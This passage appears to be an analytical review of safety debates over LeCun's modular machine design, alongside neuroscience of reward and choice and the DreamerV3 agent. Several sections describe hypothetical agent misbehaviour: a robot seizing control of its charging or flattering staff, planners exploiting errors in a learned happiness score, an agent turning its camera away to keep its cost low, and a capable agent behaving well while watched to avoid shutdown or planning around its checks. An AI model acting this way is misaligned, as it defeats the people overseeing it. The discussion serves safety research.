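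For example, a supervising program might detect that, at some point in the hospital robot's plan, a cleaning trolley would block the door to the charging room while all the staff were outside. It could stop the plan without identifying which of the robot's drives had favoured it.

This works only if the world model predicts outcomes and does not also choose actions. Vendrov pointed out that LeCun assumes this separation will survive training, without defending the assumption. If developers train the modules together, the world model or the configurator might learn an implicit policy. For instance, the robot's world model might learn to predict that the lobby is blocked whenever going through it would lead to a high cost. The plan on the supervisor's screen would then look like a sensible detour, although the world model's prediction had already ruled out the lobby.

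Readers disagreed about how likely this is. One feared that any module might become an optimiser with its own aims, because every module has to optimise something to do its job. Byrnes was moderately optimistic that developers could tailor a world model narrowly enough to prevent this. In a later discussion he added that it helps to know which parts of memory hold the world model and the critic, and how each learns, even if their contents are numbers that are hard to interpret. This is a modest benefit of module boundaries.

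Vendrov did not conclude that the design would be safe. He expected most safety-relevant behaviour to emerge from interactions between the modules, so designers could not predict it from the individual modules. He compared making the agent safe to making self-driving cars safe, which takes huge amounts of testing even though engineers understand each component. Safety would depend heavily on how much power people gave the agent, how far ahead they let it plan and how carefully they checked its plans. These checks could become very expensive. Vendrov cited a rule of thumb from computer engineering that each additional nine of reliability costs ten times as much, so 99.999% reliability would cost 1,000 times as much as 99%. A sufficiently capable agent could also learn how the checks work and plan around them.

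In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes gives four reasons not to rely on inspection. Some of what a machine learns may be impossible to describe, like the thousands of small habits that make a salesperson charismatic. Careful study might explain one entry in a world model, but there may be millions. The machine also keeps learning, so inspectors would have to keep pausing it to look again. And a company that paused its machine might lose to a careless competitor.

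The number of states to decode is a less serious problem for Vendrov's proposal than for a full account of the machine's mind, because a supervisor needs to decode only the states in the current plan. Continual learning is a bigger problem, because a decoder that worked last month may misread this month's states, and the module boundaries don't prevent this.

### Drives that favour control

In a detailed 2023 critique of LeCun's design, Byrnes agreed that it might lead to controllable AI, but only if someone worked out what to put in the intrinsic cost. He thought LeCun's own suggestions would produce a machine with reasons to escape human control.

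A robot's hunger would be a reading of its battery level. If the world model predicts that people might refuse to recharge the robot, plans that give it control over its own charging will have a lower predicted cost. It might flatter the staff into charging it, or find a socket it can use without permission. Pain has a similar effect, because people could damage the robot or fail to protect it from damage. Even curiosity gives it a reason to seek control, since people might not provide enough new things to explore.

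How strong this incentive is depends on how far ahead the machine looks. Suppose there is a 5% chance each day that the staff forget to charge the hospital robot, and a flat battery costs 40. The expected loss is

0.05 × 40 = 2 per day

If taking over the charging room has a one-off cost of 10, it is worthwhile for a robot that adds up costs over more than five days, but not for one that plans one day ahead. Like Drexler, Byrnes ties instrumental convergence to long-range goals, and in his 2026 revision he does not consider it inevitable. People have a mixture of long-range goals and other preferences, such as a wish to follow norms, and he thinks a brain-like machine might too.

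Byrnes also answered two objections to his critique. The first was that designers could delete the three drives. He answered that a learner may need curiosity to become capable at all, and that a useful goal such as inventing a better solar cell would also give the agent a reason to seek control. The second was that people could treat the machine well, since human employees have the same three drives and can be pleasant. He answered that most employees also have innate drives towards kindness and friendship, and that kind treatment does not make a sociopath kind.

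LeCun's social drives would be terms in the same sum as hunger and pain, and Byrnes saw no strong reason to expect them to outweigh the others when they conflict. His more basic objection was that nobody knows how to write the social drives.

### A trained score for human happiness

In his 2022 paper, LeCun suggests rewarding the machine when it perceives joy in people nearby, but he does not explain how to do this. Byrnes guessed at the method LeCun had in mind. Developers would film a robot's early movements and ask people to rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five points: whether the robot is interacting with people, whether it is in their company, whether they are joyful, whether they are praising it and whether anyone is in pain. They would combine the ratings into one score using a weighted average, with pain lowering the score. They would then train a neural network to predict this score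 for new frames, freeze the network and install it in the cost module.

Byrnes asked how such a machine would judge a scene in which people are strapped to beds on a permanent heroin drip and keep thanking the machine for it. The scene might score perfectly on all five points. He thought some failure of this general kind was likely, though he did not claim that the machine would necessarily aim for this outcome, just as most people do not seek out heroin.

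He traced the danger to two predictions. The score has to generalize from the frames that people rated to situations nobody has rated, and the critic has to generalize from the costs the machine has experienced to plans it has never tried. Networks often make mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, and this machine's planning would favor some of those mistakes. It takes the plan with the lowest predicted cost, and a terrible plan that the score or the critic wrongly rates as wonderful has a very low predicted cost.

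Suppose one plan in a million fools the score, and that every such plan looks better than any honest one. If the planner compares N plans drawn at random, the chance that it picks a bad one is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N

This probability is about 0.1% for 1,000 plans, 63% for a million and more than 99.99% for ten million. Searching more plans therefore makes this machine more dangerous, even though the score is as accurate as before. Real planners do not sample at random, but LeCun's preferred method might find the mistakes even faster because it follows the gradient of the cost function. Researchers usually use the same technique to construct images that a neural network will misclassify.

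One could penalise plans that differ too much from anything in the training data. Byrnes saw promise in this, but thought the obvious versions would cripple the machine's ability to learn and invent. LeCun wants a machine that can accomplish new tasks without any training for them, so a strong penalty on unfamiliar plans would defeat much of its purpose.

Byrnes argues convincingly that nobody can yet justify trusting such a score, but he doesn't show that every possible score would fail. He thinks the human equivalent of the intrinsic cost would probably fit into hundreds of lines of pseudocode, or perhaps a few thousand, though nobody knows what those lines are. His critique is also weaker against LeCun's low-level rules. A rule about the distance between a knife and a person leaves much less to interpretation than a score for joy, although a planner could still exploit an error in how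 the robot perceives people.

### What the cost module reads

A commenter objected that Byrnes had given the cost module the wrong input. Byrnes used video, but in LeCun's design the module receives the abstract state produced by perception and the world model. If the world model has a good concept of a person in pain, a score based on that concept might be harder to fool than one based on detecting grimaces in pixels.

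Byrnes accepted that this might reduce the first problem, but thought both would remain. It would also make the labels harder to get right, because the state may include how the machine is thinking about a scene as well as what is in it. If someone feels physically well but is distressed, the right score depends on whether the machine is considering their physical comfort or their distress, and human raters would have to work that out from numbers they cannot interpret.

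He also pointed out that the world model keeps learning while the intrinsic cost must never change. The boundary that protects the cost module from tampering also prevents it from adjusting to changes in the world model. For example, a high value of the 40th number in the state might at first mean that a person is crying. Further learning could give that number another meaning, but the fixed intrinsic cost would still score it as a sign of distress.

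Another commenter suggested training a model on videos to predict what a typical person would feel in each situation. Byrnes replied that a model trained to predict the next frame can only predict frames, so it would still need labelled examples to learn to rate feelings. He had assumed that developers would pretrain the network on video anyway, and didn't think this step was the difficult one.

A third objection was that an agent that cannot change how it is scored can still control what the score detects. If the hospital robot's intrinsic cost rises whenever it perceives a patient in pain, it could keep the cost low by turning its camera to the wall. LeCun's planner would avoid this mistake if its world model represented patients out of view and the cost applied to them as well. But the intrinsic cost would then depend even more on a learned module.

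### Leventov's altruism controller

In a reply to Byrnes, Roman Leventov, who writes about AI safety, doubted that conflicting drives were a defect, since people are also torn between selfish and social motives and a completely obedient robot would be dangerous in the wrong hands. He proposed modifying LeCun's design by adding an "Altruism Controller", a module that records how much the social and self-interested terms contribute to the machine's plans.

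The normal balance of cost terms would depend on the level of planning. When the robot opens a cupboard to look for a knife, saving power and gaining information can dominate. Its plan for the whole day should depend mainly on whether people will be happy at the end of it. If social terms normally account for 70% of the cost in a day's plan and suddenly fall to 10%, the controller would send the plan back to a higher level, or have the configurator adjust the actor before it tries again.

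The controller could catch a robot that had started to plan its day around the charging room. It would do little about the heroin drip, because that plan scores well on the social terms, and the robot would register as caring about almost nothing except human joy. Leventov acknowledged that the controller might fail or the machine might tamper with it, and he did not claim that his version was provably safe.

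He also suggested adding parts to the critic that would check whether a plan meets human standards in ethics, psychology, science and other fields, though he accepted that people disagree about many of them. Byrnes replied that he would have no idea what code to write even if only one person's opinions counted.

Leventov proposed a way to fix the mismatch between a frozen cost module and a changing world model. Engineers can replace any module between versions, so immutability is a matter of how slowly a module changes. He would slow learning in the upper levels of the world model until the cost module, the inspection tools and the public could keep up, perhaps with little change over any five-year period. This would address Byrnes's objection directly, but it would sacrifice much of the quick adaptation LeCun wants from his machine. A company that accepted the delay would also face the competition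 from careless rivals that Byrnes describes.

### Good behaviour in language models

Today's language models usually interpret instructions sensibly. If someone asks a coding assistant to make sure a file has no memory leaks, it seldom deletes all the code, although an empty file would technically meet the request. This might suggest that machines learn what people mean without anyone writing a perfect cost function.

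Byrnes argues that this success may not carry over to brain-like machines. In his view, language models owe their abilities overwhelmingly to imitation. They learn to continue text that people wrote and so pick up human ways of carrying out a request, whereas a brain-like agent would find its own ways of getting reward. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) goes further, arguing that reinforcement learning entirely determines the competent behaviour of brains and brain-like AGI. A brain-like agent might know what people meant and still have no motive to do it.

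The contrast between language models and brain-like agents is useful but less sharp than it sounds. Developers also train language models with reinforcement learning, using human ratings or automatic checks of programs and proofs, as LeCun describes in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). Byrnes himself says that many reasons for feeling good about language models apply less and less over time. A brain-like agent can also use imitation, since LeCun allows his machine to learn part of its critic by watching experts. How much the reassurance carries over to such an agent would depend on how much of its behaviour came from imitation rather than from planning to minimise a cost.

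He makes a similar point about testing. Developers of agents usually train one, watch what it does, switch it off if it misbehaves and adjust the reward. This works well with current systems. But a machine that plans well enough would treat being switched off as an obstacle, and could avoid it by behaving well while the developers are watching. Good results in early tests would then be weak evidence about later behaviour. This is a serious objection to treating safety as ordinary engineering, although it applies only to a machine that can predict its developers' reactions and has a goal that their intervention would frustrate.

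### Leaving out the goals

Since these difficulties come from the parts that evaluate and choose, a designer might try leaving those parts out. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Jeff Hawkins compares the neocortex to a map, which can show the way to a place but has no desire to go there. He argues that an intelligent machine would have motives only if its designers deliberately added them. To be dangerous, he says, it would also have to ignore every instruction after the first and control enough resources that no one could stop it. He thinks both are improbable, and expects engineers to build in safeguards like the automatic brakes in his car.

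Hawkins also wants machines that do things, such as construction robots on Mars, and he notes that nobody would want the robots to lie idle all day. To make them build, they need a counterpart of the Steering Subsystem, which Byrnes calls the Judge in his reply to Hawkins. If the Judge understands the world, it needs motives of its own, and the same problem arises for those motives. If it is a simple program, it can only approximate what people want. One reader suggested a neural network trained to recognise good plans, without motives. Byrnes did not rule this out, but asked how anyone would train it, and whether 5,000 examples of obedience and 5,000 of disobedience would be enough. That network would face the same unfamiliar situations as the score for human happiness.

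Hawkins's own project already gives the map ways to act. *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) describes Monty, a system of repeated modules inspired by columns of the neocortex. Each module learns models of objects and can use them to propose "goal-states", which other modules break down into simpler ones or the motor system acts on directly. In the version that *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) tests, every learning module contains a "Goal State Generator". This does not refute Hawkins, because a module can work out how to turn a cup around without any drive to do so. But Clay and colleagues want developers to assemble these modules into applications as different as drones and smart homes, so whoever builds the application will supply the motives.

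Byrnes was once attracted to the idea of a predictor without rewards, but he gave it up partly because he came to doubt that it could be competent. Solving a hard problem requires breaking it down, trying several approaches and abandoning the ones that lead nowhere. He argued that people learn to do this because some thoughts are more rewarding than others. A system can't learn it from prediction errors alone, because a prediction such as "I will now think about the second step" comes true whenever the system acts on it, whether or not the thought helps. A useful system therefore needs some other standard for choosing what to compute.

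### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues proposed the most developed version of this idea in 2025, a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting on it. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. They regard agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to affect the world, and would keep the intelligence but minimize the other two.

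The system would report probabilities and take into account that its theories might be wrong. For a question about harm, the calculation is

P(harm | action) = the sum over all theories of P(harm | action, theory) × P(theory | data)

As an illustration, suppose the system gives a 90% probability to a theory that the hospital floor is dry, in which case a fast turn injures someone one time in 1,000. It gives 10% to a theory that the floor is wet, in which case the turn injures someone three times in ten. The answer is

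0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0309

or about 3%. With a limit of 1%, the turn is too dangerous, although a system that relied on its favourite theory would have put the risk at only 0.1%. Bengio and colleagues suggest using such estimates to block dangerous actions by other AI agents. LeCun's guardrails have a similar purpose, but in April 2026 he advised researchers to abandon probabilistic models in favour of models that score how well things fit together. His planner could still look at several possible futures, but would not automatically know how likely each one is.

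A Scientist AI cannot consider every possible theory, so it also has to choose which ones to consider. Byrnes's objection applies to this choice, but it does not show that the system would need goals in the world. Training could reward the choices solely for making answers more accurate, much as a chess program learns which moves to examine without acquiring goals beyond the game. The risk is greater if training rewards forecasts that come true after people have read them. A forecast that the lobby will be empty might persuade everyone to avoid it, and the system could learn to favour forecasts that make themselves true.

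Users could also supply what is missing. To make an agent, someone only has to ask about each available action and carry out the one with the best answer:

chosen action = the action a for which P(goal | a) is highest

A short program could repeat this every second. The predictor would have no more goals than before, but the whole system would be an agent, just as LeCun's world model is with an actor attached. Byrnes thought people would want robots and a life without work too much to settle for a tool, and that they could not agree to stop at tools without very strong proof that agents were dangerous. Using a Scientist AI to filter another agent's actions assumes that such agents will exist. The filter protects people only if it checks every action and the agent cannot find a harmful action that the filter rates as safe.

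### Separate roles for separate systems

In his 2023 open agency model, Drexler accepts that people will want AI to help with large, ambitious projects. He bases the model on human institutions. Some AI systems propose plans, and others criticise them or predict their results. People choose a plan, and further systems carry out limited parts of it while others monitor the work. A hospital could ask several competing systems how to reorganise its deliveries, have others look for dangers in each proposal, and let its managers decide.

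The proposers correspond to LeCun's actor, the forecasters to his world model and the critics to part of his cost module. But one total cost guides every plan in LeCun's machine, whereas in Drexler's arrangement the proposers and critics can have different training and opposing incentives, and someone outside all these systems makes the choice. That gives more chances to catch a bad plan. It would help less if the systems were copies of one model with the same blind spots, or if training rewarded the proposers for winning approval, because they would then learn to exploit the critics' mistakes just as LeCun's planner would exploit a flawed cost.

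The main objection is that people may not keep the roles separate. Ngo's point about the redundant chief executive applies here. After approving every recommendation for a year, hospital managers may decide to approve them automatically and give the systems a standing instruction to reduce the total cost of deliveries. No one would have changed any of the systems, but together they would now choose plans, act on them and plan again to pursue one objective indefinitely.

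## Evidence from the brain on unity and conflict of goals

LeCun and Byrnes both appeal to the brain, where specialised regions somehow produce the behaviour of a single animal that eats, flees or looks for a mate. Neuroscientists can learn which brain activity accompanies a choice by recording neurons or scanning people. They have to stimulate or silence a region, or study people after surgery or injury, to learn what that activity causes. Neither approach can show that an animal maximises one fixed quantity over its life, because many different objectives would produce the same few choices in a laboratory.

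### Dopamine as a teaching signal

Neurons in the midbrain release the chemical dopamine in many other parts of the brain. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared recordings of these neurons in monkeys with a learning algorithm from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever when a small light came on, and then received a drop of fruit juice. At first, most of the neurons fired a burst when the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped below its resting rate at the moment the juice would have come.

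The algorithm calculates a quantity that behaves in the same way, the reward prediction error:

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, V is the predicted total of future reward, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that a drop of juice is worth 1, that γ is 1, and that the monkey expects nothing until the light comes on. Then

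juice before training = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1

light after training = 0 + 1 − 0 = 1

juice after training = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0

missing juice after training = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1

which matches the two bursts, the lack of response and the drop in firing. The learner uses δ to correct V. With a learning rate of 0.2, the first surprise raises the prediction from 0 to 0.2, and the next drop of juice produces an error of only 0.8. This also explains why a rat that already knows that a light predicts food learns nothing about a sound that later accompanies the light. The food is no longer a surprise, so there is no error to learn from.

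Most of the dopamine neurons responded in much the same way, whether the reward was juice or a morsel of apple. Their output also reaches many brain regions at once. This looks like a single number training many modules, as a reward does in an artificial agent. The match is slightly less impressive than it seems, because data on animal learning had inspired the algorithm, although those data were about behaviour and not dopamine.

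Recordings cannot show that the signal causes learning, so Schultz and colleagues cite experiments that interfered with the dopamine system. Rats press a bar to stimulate pathways linked to dopamine neurons, often choosing this over food or sex. Animals also learn more slowly to press for food when a drug blocks their dopamine receptors. These results show that dopamine affects motivation and learning, but the experiments are too crude to test the formula.

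Schultz and colleagues also saw a problem with a single number, because a thirsty animal that learns only that things went better than expected may start approaching food. They thought other parts of the brain probably kept track of which reward had arrived. Byrnes's scorecard of separate forecasts is one proposal for how the brain could do this.

### Later revisions to the dopamine account

Some later experiments made the dopamine signal look more like the evaluation a unified agent would need. *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* describes recordings from 83 dopamine neurons in monkeys that received juice from gambles. One gamble gave 0.1 or 0.4 millilitres, another 0.5 or 0.8, and a third 0.9 or 1.2. The better outcome was always 0.15 millilitres above its gamble's average, so a signal that reflected only volume would have been the same each time. Instead,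 the responses followed marginal utility, meaning how much the extra juice was worth to the monkey, which the researchers had estimated from its choices.

*Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors* (Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum, 2016) found that dopamine neurons in rats respond to cues that have never been paired with a reward, if the rat can infer that the cue is valuable. The neurons responded to these inferred values as they did to values learned directly from reward, so a planning system and a habit system could share one teaching signal.

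Other findings fit less well with the idea that dopamine signals a single number. Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019), in *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors*, found that groups of dopamine neurons carry information about what was unexpected, not just how good it was. Regions that receive dopamine also differ. In *Dissociable responses to punishment in distinct striatal regions during reversal learning*, an imaging study of people whose rewards and punishments kept changing places, the front lower part of the striatum responded to both unexpected rewards and unexpected punishments, while areas further back and higher up responded only to rewards. The scanner measured blood oxygen, though, so the difference may not come from dopamine.

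*Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a paper that applies the theory to autism therapy, reviews the evidence and concludes that a single number cannot account for all dopamine responses across tasks and brain regions. It also cites recent single-neuron recordings which suggest that part of the supposed teaching signal may regulate behaviour as it happens. The paper presents these findings as complications and keeps prediction error as the core of the theory.

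Having several teaching signals does not give an animal several goals, and the same is true of Marblestone's cost functions. But an engineer who tries to copy the brain by sending every module the same number as a teaching signal is now copying a simplified account of how the brain works.

### Actor and critic in the striatum

The striatum, a major target of dopamine neurons, may contain the two parts that engineers call the actor and the critic. O'Doherty, Dayan and colleagues looked for them by scanning people during two versions of a task (*Dissociable Roles of Ventral and Dorsal Striatum in Instrumental Conditioning*, 2004). In one, participants chose between two images that led to fruit juice 60% and 30% of the time. In the other, a computer chose, and participants only pressed a button to show which image it had picked. A critic has to predict juice in both versions, but an actor has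 something to learn only when the person chooses.

O'Doherty and colleagues calculated the prediction error for each moment of the task and searched for brain activity that rose and fell with it. They found such activity in the lower (ventral) striatum in both versions, but in part of the upper (dorsal) striatum only when people made their own choices. This pattern would be expected if the ventral striatum is the critic and the dorsal striatum is the actor. Movement alone cannot explain the difference, since participants pressed a button in both versions, but attention might, because people may pay closer attention when the choice is theirs.

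Evidence from rats supports a somewhat different division of labour. *Separate neural substrates for skill learning and performance* (2007) reports that the ventral striatum is critical for learning a skill, while the dorsal striatum matters for performing it but not for learning it. This fits poorly with the standard theory, in which the actor learns from the critic's errors, and the paper calls the ventral striatum a "director" instead. In *Distinct prediction errors in mesostriatal circuits of the human brain mediate learning*, Colas, Pauli and colleagues (2017) used sharper scans and a task that separated errors about how good a situation is from errors about how good an action is, and found evidence of both. An actor and critic need only the first kind, so the brain may combine actor-critic learning with a method that values actions directly.

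LeCun compares his intrinsic cost, which never learns, to reward structures in the basal ganglia. But in these scans, activity in the striatum, the largest part of the basal ganglia, follows errors in learned predictions. Byrnes puts his trained forecasters mostly in the striatum, which fits the scans better. LeCun's design would work equally well with the labels changed, but the example shows that a column of matching brain regions is weak evidence for a design.

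### A central switch for actions

Many systems in an animal's brain may compete to control its one body. *The basal ganglia* (Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney, 1999) proposes that the basal ganglia resolve this competition by acting as a central switch. For example, separate systems for feeding, drinking and escape would each send the basal ganglia a signal of their urgency, or salience, which depends on things like how hungry the animal is and whether food is in sight. The switch would then give the most urgent system control of the muscles.

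In this switch, output neurons in the basal ganglia fire constantly, around 60 times a second in primates, and hold back the brain's movement systems. When one system is selected, the neurons restraining it stop firing while the others continue. Feedback then gives the selected system some extra support. Without it, an animal that was about equally hungry and thirsty might take one bite, walk to the water, take one sip and walk back, much like the hospital robot that keeps switching between two lifts.

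Redgrave and colleagues argue that evolution would favour a central switch because it saves wiring. If n systems settle their conflicts by inhibiting one another directly, they need n(n − 1) connections, but with a switch they need only 2n. For ten systems that is

direct inhibition = 10 × 9 = 90

central switch = 2 × 10 = 20

and an eleventh system would add 20 connections to the first arrangement and two to the second.

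The evidence for the brake is causal. When experimenters inject a drug that silences output neurons on one of these pathways, a rat seems unable to stop itself from turning towards anything that touches its whiskers and, if possible, biting it. In *Making decisions in the dark basement of the brain*, Humphries and Gurney look back after two decades and describe how their group and others turned the proposal into computer models and used it to control robots. They admit that the original model was flawed, partly because they treated a nucleus as uniform when it contains at least two kinds of cell, but they defend the model as useful. Redgrave and colleagues point out that most people can walk and chew gum at once, and they think selection happens at many levels throughout the brain, not only in the basal ganglia.

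A central switch explains why an animal does not try to feed and flee at the same time, but it does not show that feeding and fleeing serve a common objective. The switch needs a common scale of urgency, but urgency is not the same as expected benefit over a lifetime, and a system could win just by sending a stronger signal. Redgrave and colleagues note that grooming must sometimes win over needs that seem more pressing, and they rely on evolution and learning to set signal strengths that allow this. The animal will do one thing at a time even if these strengths are badly set, but if they are well set, it will also behave as if it were weighing everything against one goal.

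### Drives in the hypothalamus

Small groups of cells in the hypothalamus are among the systems that compete to control the body, and experiments on mice give strong causal evidence that different groups drive different behaviours. In 2011 Yexica Aponte and colleagues used light to activate one group of hunger-related cells in well-fed mice, and the mice began to eat voraciously within minutes. The same year, Dayu Lin and colleagues activated cells in another part of the hypothalamus, and male mice attacked other males, females and even an inflated glove. Many of the cells that were active when a mouse attacked stopped firing when it mated, which suggests that the two behaviours inhibit each other.

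This does not prove that a mouse is several agents, because LeCun's machine would also go and charge its battery, whatever else was happening, if an engineer multiplied the weight on its hunger term by fifty. Strengthening one drive until it controls behavior does not show whether the drives are normally added together or compete for control. The attack on the glove perhaps suggests that they compete, since it does nothing for the mouse unless attacking is rewarding in itself.

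A better test would set two drives against each other at natural strengths and measure how much of one offsets the other. *Separation of Channels Subserving Approach and Avoidance/Escape* describes conflict between the systems for energy balance and defence, and attributes its resolution to the basal ganglia. If a hungry mouse accepted more danger for more food, it would be trading safety off against food, though the danger it accepted for a given amount of food would change once it had eaten.

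### A common scale of value

People trade off different things, such as money against food or an evening's work against seeing friends. Levy and Glimcher (2012), in *The root of all value*, argued that the brain does this by valuing every option on one scale. They combined 13 imaging studies in which people received or chose money, food, drink, social approval, pain or the sight of attractive faces. In each study, activity related to value peaked in much the same small region low in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain.

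As Levy and Glimcher themselves point out, a region whose activity rises with the value of both food and money might still use a separate scale for each. If a person is indifferent between a sandwich and four pounds, a common scale requires the same activity for both. Only two of the 13 studies could test this, one with money and attractive faces and the other with money and food, and both found the expected match. All 13 studies used money, which people already use to compare things, so the region might be tracking something like a price.

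Brain activity reliably correlates with subjective value. *The valuation system* (2013) combined 206 imaging studies and found this correlation across them. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* questions whether there is a common currency for value, but accepts that the same regions seem to encode the value of smells, tastes, faces and natural scenes.

*The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* takes a middle position, that the brain puts rewards on a common scale but does not convert them into a common currency. In brain scans, a taste in the mouth and warmth on the hand produced activity over the same range. But the brain still has to represent which reward is which, because getting food and getting warm take different actions. This would solve the problem of the thirsty animal that approaches food.

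Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that the brain normally calculates economic value. Nobody can measure value directly, and brain activity that appears to represent it could instead reflect attention, movement planning or the vigour of a response, all of which also increase with value. People often don't need to calculate value to make a choice. Someone who is very thirsty can choose an orange over a car without working out what either is worth. People can also compare options on the most important feature and go on to the next only if the first doesn't decide the choice. This procedure can produce a stable preference for A over B, B over C and C over A, which no utility function can represent.

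Hayden and Niv propose instead that the brain learns directly what to do. Some reinforcement learning algorithms do this by adjusting the probability of each action according to the reward that followed, without storing a value for the action. Hayden and Niv cite the economist Milton Friedman's example of an expert billiards player, who makes shots as if he knew geometry. An animal could likewise choose as if it had compared values.

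Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, replies that these algorithms still need a common currency while they learn. An action becomes more likely because total reward went up, and that total combines rewards from food, safety and company. A learner can therefore use value to train its choices without using it when it chooses. LeCun's reflex policy works in a similar way. Sripada's claim that every reinforcement learning algorithm uses a common currency is true largely because engineers give such algorithms a single reward, so it does not show that the brain has a common currency. Sripada agrees that evidence could prove the view false in particular areas of psychology.

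The scans give moderate support to the idea that a brain can compare different kinds of goods on a single scale when it needs to. They give much less support to the stronger idea, built literally into LeCun's design, that every deliberate choice depends on a single total value.

### Planning and habit

Someone whose office has moved may set off for work and turn towards the old building. Neuroscientists explain such lapses with two controllers, one that plans with a model of the world and one that relies on values stored from past rewards. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* describes a rule for choosing between them that Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005. Under this rule, each controller estimates the value of every action and how uncertain that estimate is, and the brain uses the more certain estimate for each action.

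Suppose the planner estimates the value of a new route at 0.6 with an uncertainty of 0.1, and the habit system estimates it at 0.9 with an uncertainty of 0.3. The brain uses 0.6, the less uncertain estimate. After a hundred more journeys, the habit system's uncertainty may have fallen to 0.05, while the planner's remains higher because it cannot compute every possible consequence. The brain then uses the habit system's estimate. This explains why planning dominates early and habit takes over with practice.

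*Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control* (Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2013) provided causal evidence that the balance between planning and stored values can shift. Disrupting an area at the front of the brain's right side made people rely less on planning and more on stored values. Disrupting the same area on the left impaired planning only in people with poor working memory. The experiment shows that planning depends on this area, but it does not show that the brain follows Daw's rule.

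The rule for choosing between planning and habit remains unsettled. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* calls for much more work on it and describes an alternative in which the planner trains the habit system by replaying examples, so the two hardly need to compete. LeCun's machine turns plans into habits in a similar way. In *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty*, people planned more as a task became more complex, but fell back on stored values when it was also uncertain. Sripada cites experiments by Kool, Gershman and Cushman in which people planned more when the stakes were higher, but only if planning improved their results. This suggests the brain weighs the benefits of planning against its drawbacks, which would give it a common currency for choosing between controllers.

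These controllers differ in how they try to get reward, not in what counts as reward, so they are poor evidence that a brain has conflicting goals. They often lead to the same action. They conflict when something changes and the stored values are temporarily out of date, as the habits of LeCun's machine can be. The balance between the two controllers can also go wrong for longer, and *Neurocomputational model of compulsivity* models obsessive-compulsive disorder as such an imbalance. A modular machine with both a planner and habits would need a rule for balancing them. Brain research offers several candidates for LeCun's configurator but no settled answer.

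### Split brains

Striking evidence about unity comes from patients whose surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, to treat severe epilepsy. Each half mainly receives input from the opposite side of the visual field and controls the opposite hand. In the classic experiments, patients responded well when the half that received the image of an object also controlled the responding hand, but badly when the other half controlled it.

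*A little history goes a long way* notes that these patients seem surprisingly ordinary outside the laboratory. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* describes some exceptions, patients who know what they want to wear but find one hand reaching for something else. They experience this as an annoying misbehaviour of the hand and do not report a second person inside them. Their reports are weak evidence against there being one, though, because usually only one half of the brain can speak.

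Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged the classic account in 2017. They tested two patients who could report an object anywhere in view, using either hand or speech, but could not compare objects on opposite sides. They concluded that the surgery had divided perception but left a single conscious agent. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (2025) found otherwise in a new group of adults, one to six years after surgery. Every patient with a complete cut did well on tasks that needed only one half of the brain, did poorly on tasks that needed both, and showed no sign of unified control of the hands. One patient whose surgeons had spared the splenium, the rear part of the corpus callosum, showed no disconnection. This single case suggests that a fairly small connection may be enough to keep the two halves working together.

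The newer results make it hard to claim that control of the body stays unified after a complete cut. They are weak evidence about goals, because the surgery leaves the two halves connected to the same brainstem and hypothalamus. *An information integration theory of consciousness* argues that each half has its own private experience but that emotional arousal still seems to reach both, probably through these deeper structures. If Byrnes is right that innate drives come from these structures, each patient has two learners that share one source of reward. The two learners could have the same goal and still act against each other, like two robots that read the same battery gauge but pull the charging plug in opposite directions because they cannot communicate.

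## Experiments with modular agents that learn or plan

Engineers can remove, replace or stop training one module of an artificial agent and then run the same task again, whereas researchers who study split brains can only work with the cuts that surgeons have already made. Engineers also know what trains each part and where the objective comes from, because they chose both. The agents they have built so far are much simpler than LeCun's full blueprint, and most act only in games, in simulations or on a tabletop.

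### Dreamer: three networks and one reward

DreamerV3 is a program that learns to play video games and control simulated robots. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues built it from three neural networks: a world model, a critic and an actor. They described it in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), and *Nature* published the work in 2025. The networks train at the same time on a stored record of the agent's experience, but each has its own training target.

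The world model turns each image into a compact description and learns to predict the next description, the next reward and whether the game will continue. It also learns to reconstruct the image from the description, which helps keep the descriptions informative. The critic learns to predict total reward, and the actor learns to choose actions that increase it. The actor also gets a small bonus for varying its choices, so that it keeps exploring.

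The actor learns only from imagined experience, and the critic mostly does. Starting from a remembered situation, the world model simulates a short run in which the actor chooses the actions. The program then works backwards through the run and calculates a return for each step:

return = reward + 0.997 × c × (value of what follows)

Here c is 1 if the world model predicts that the game will continue and 0 if it predicts that it will end. The value of what follows is a blend of the critic's forecast and the return from the next step. If an action's return is higher than the critic's forecast, training makes the actor more likely to choose that action again.

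Suppose that digging straight down in a game would earn a reward of 1 and then drop the player into lava. A detour would earn nothing at first but lead to rewards worth 5. Then

digging down = 1 + 0.997 × 0 × 5 = 1

detour = 0 + 0.997 × 1 × 5 = 4.99

and training favours the detour. The designer does not have to reward survival, because death cuts off every other reward. This is instrumental convergence on a very small scale. Survival is not the training target of any of the three networks, but the agent they form has a reason to stay alive.

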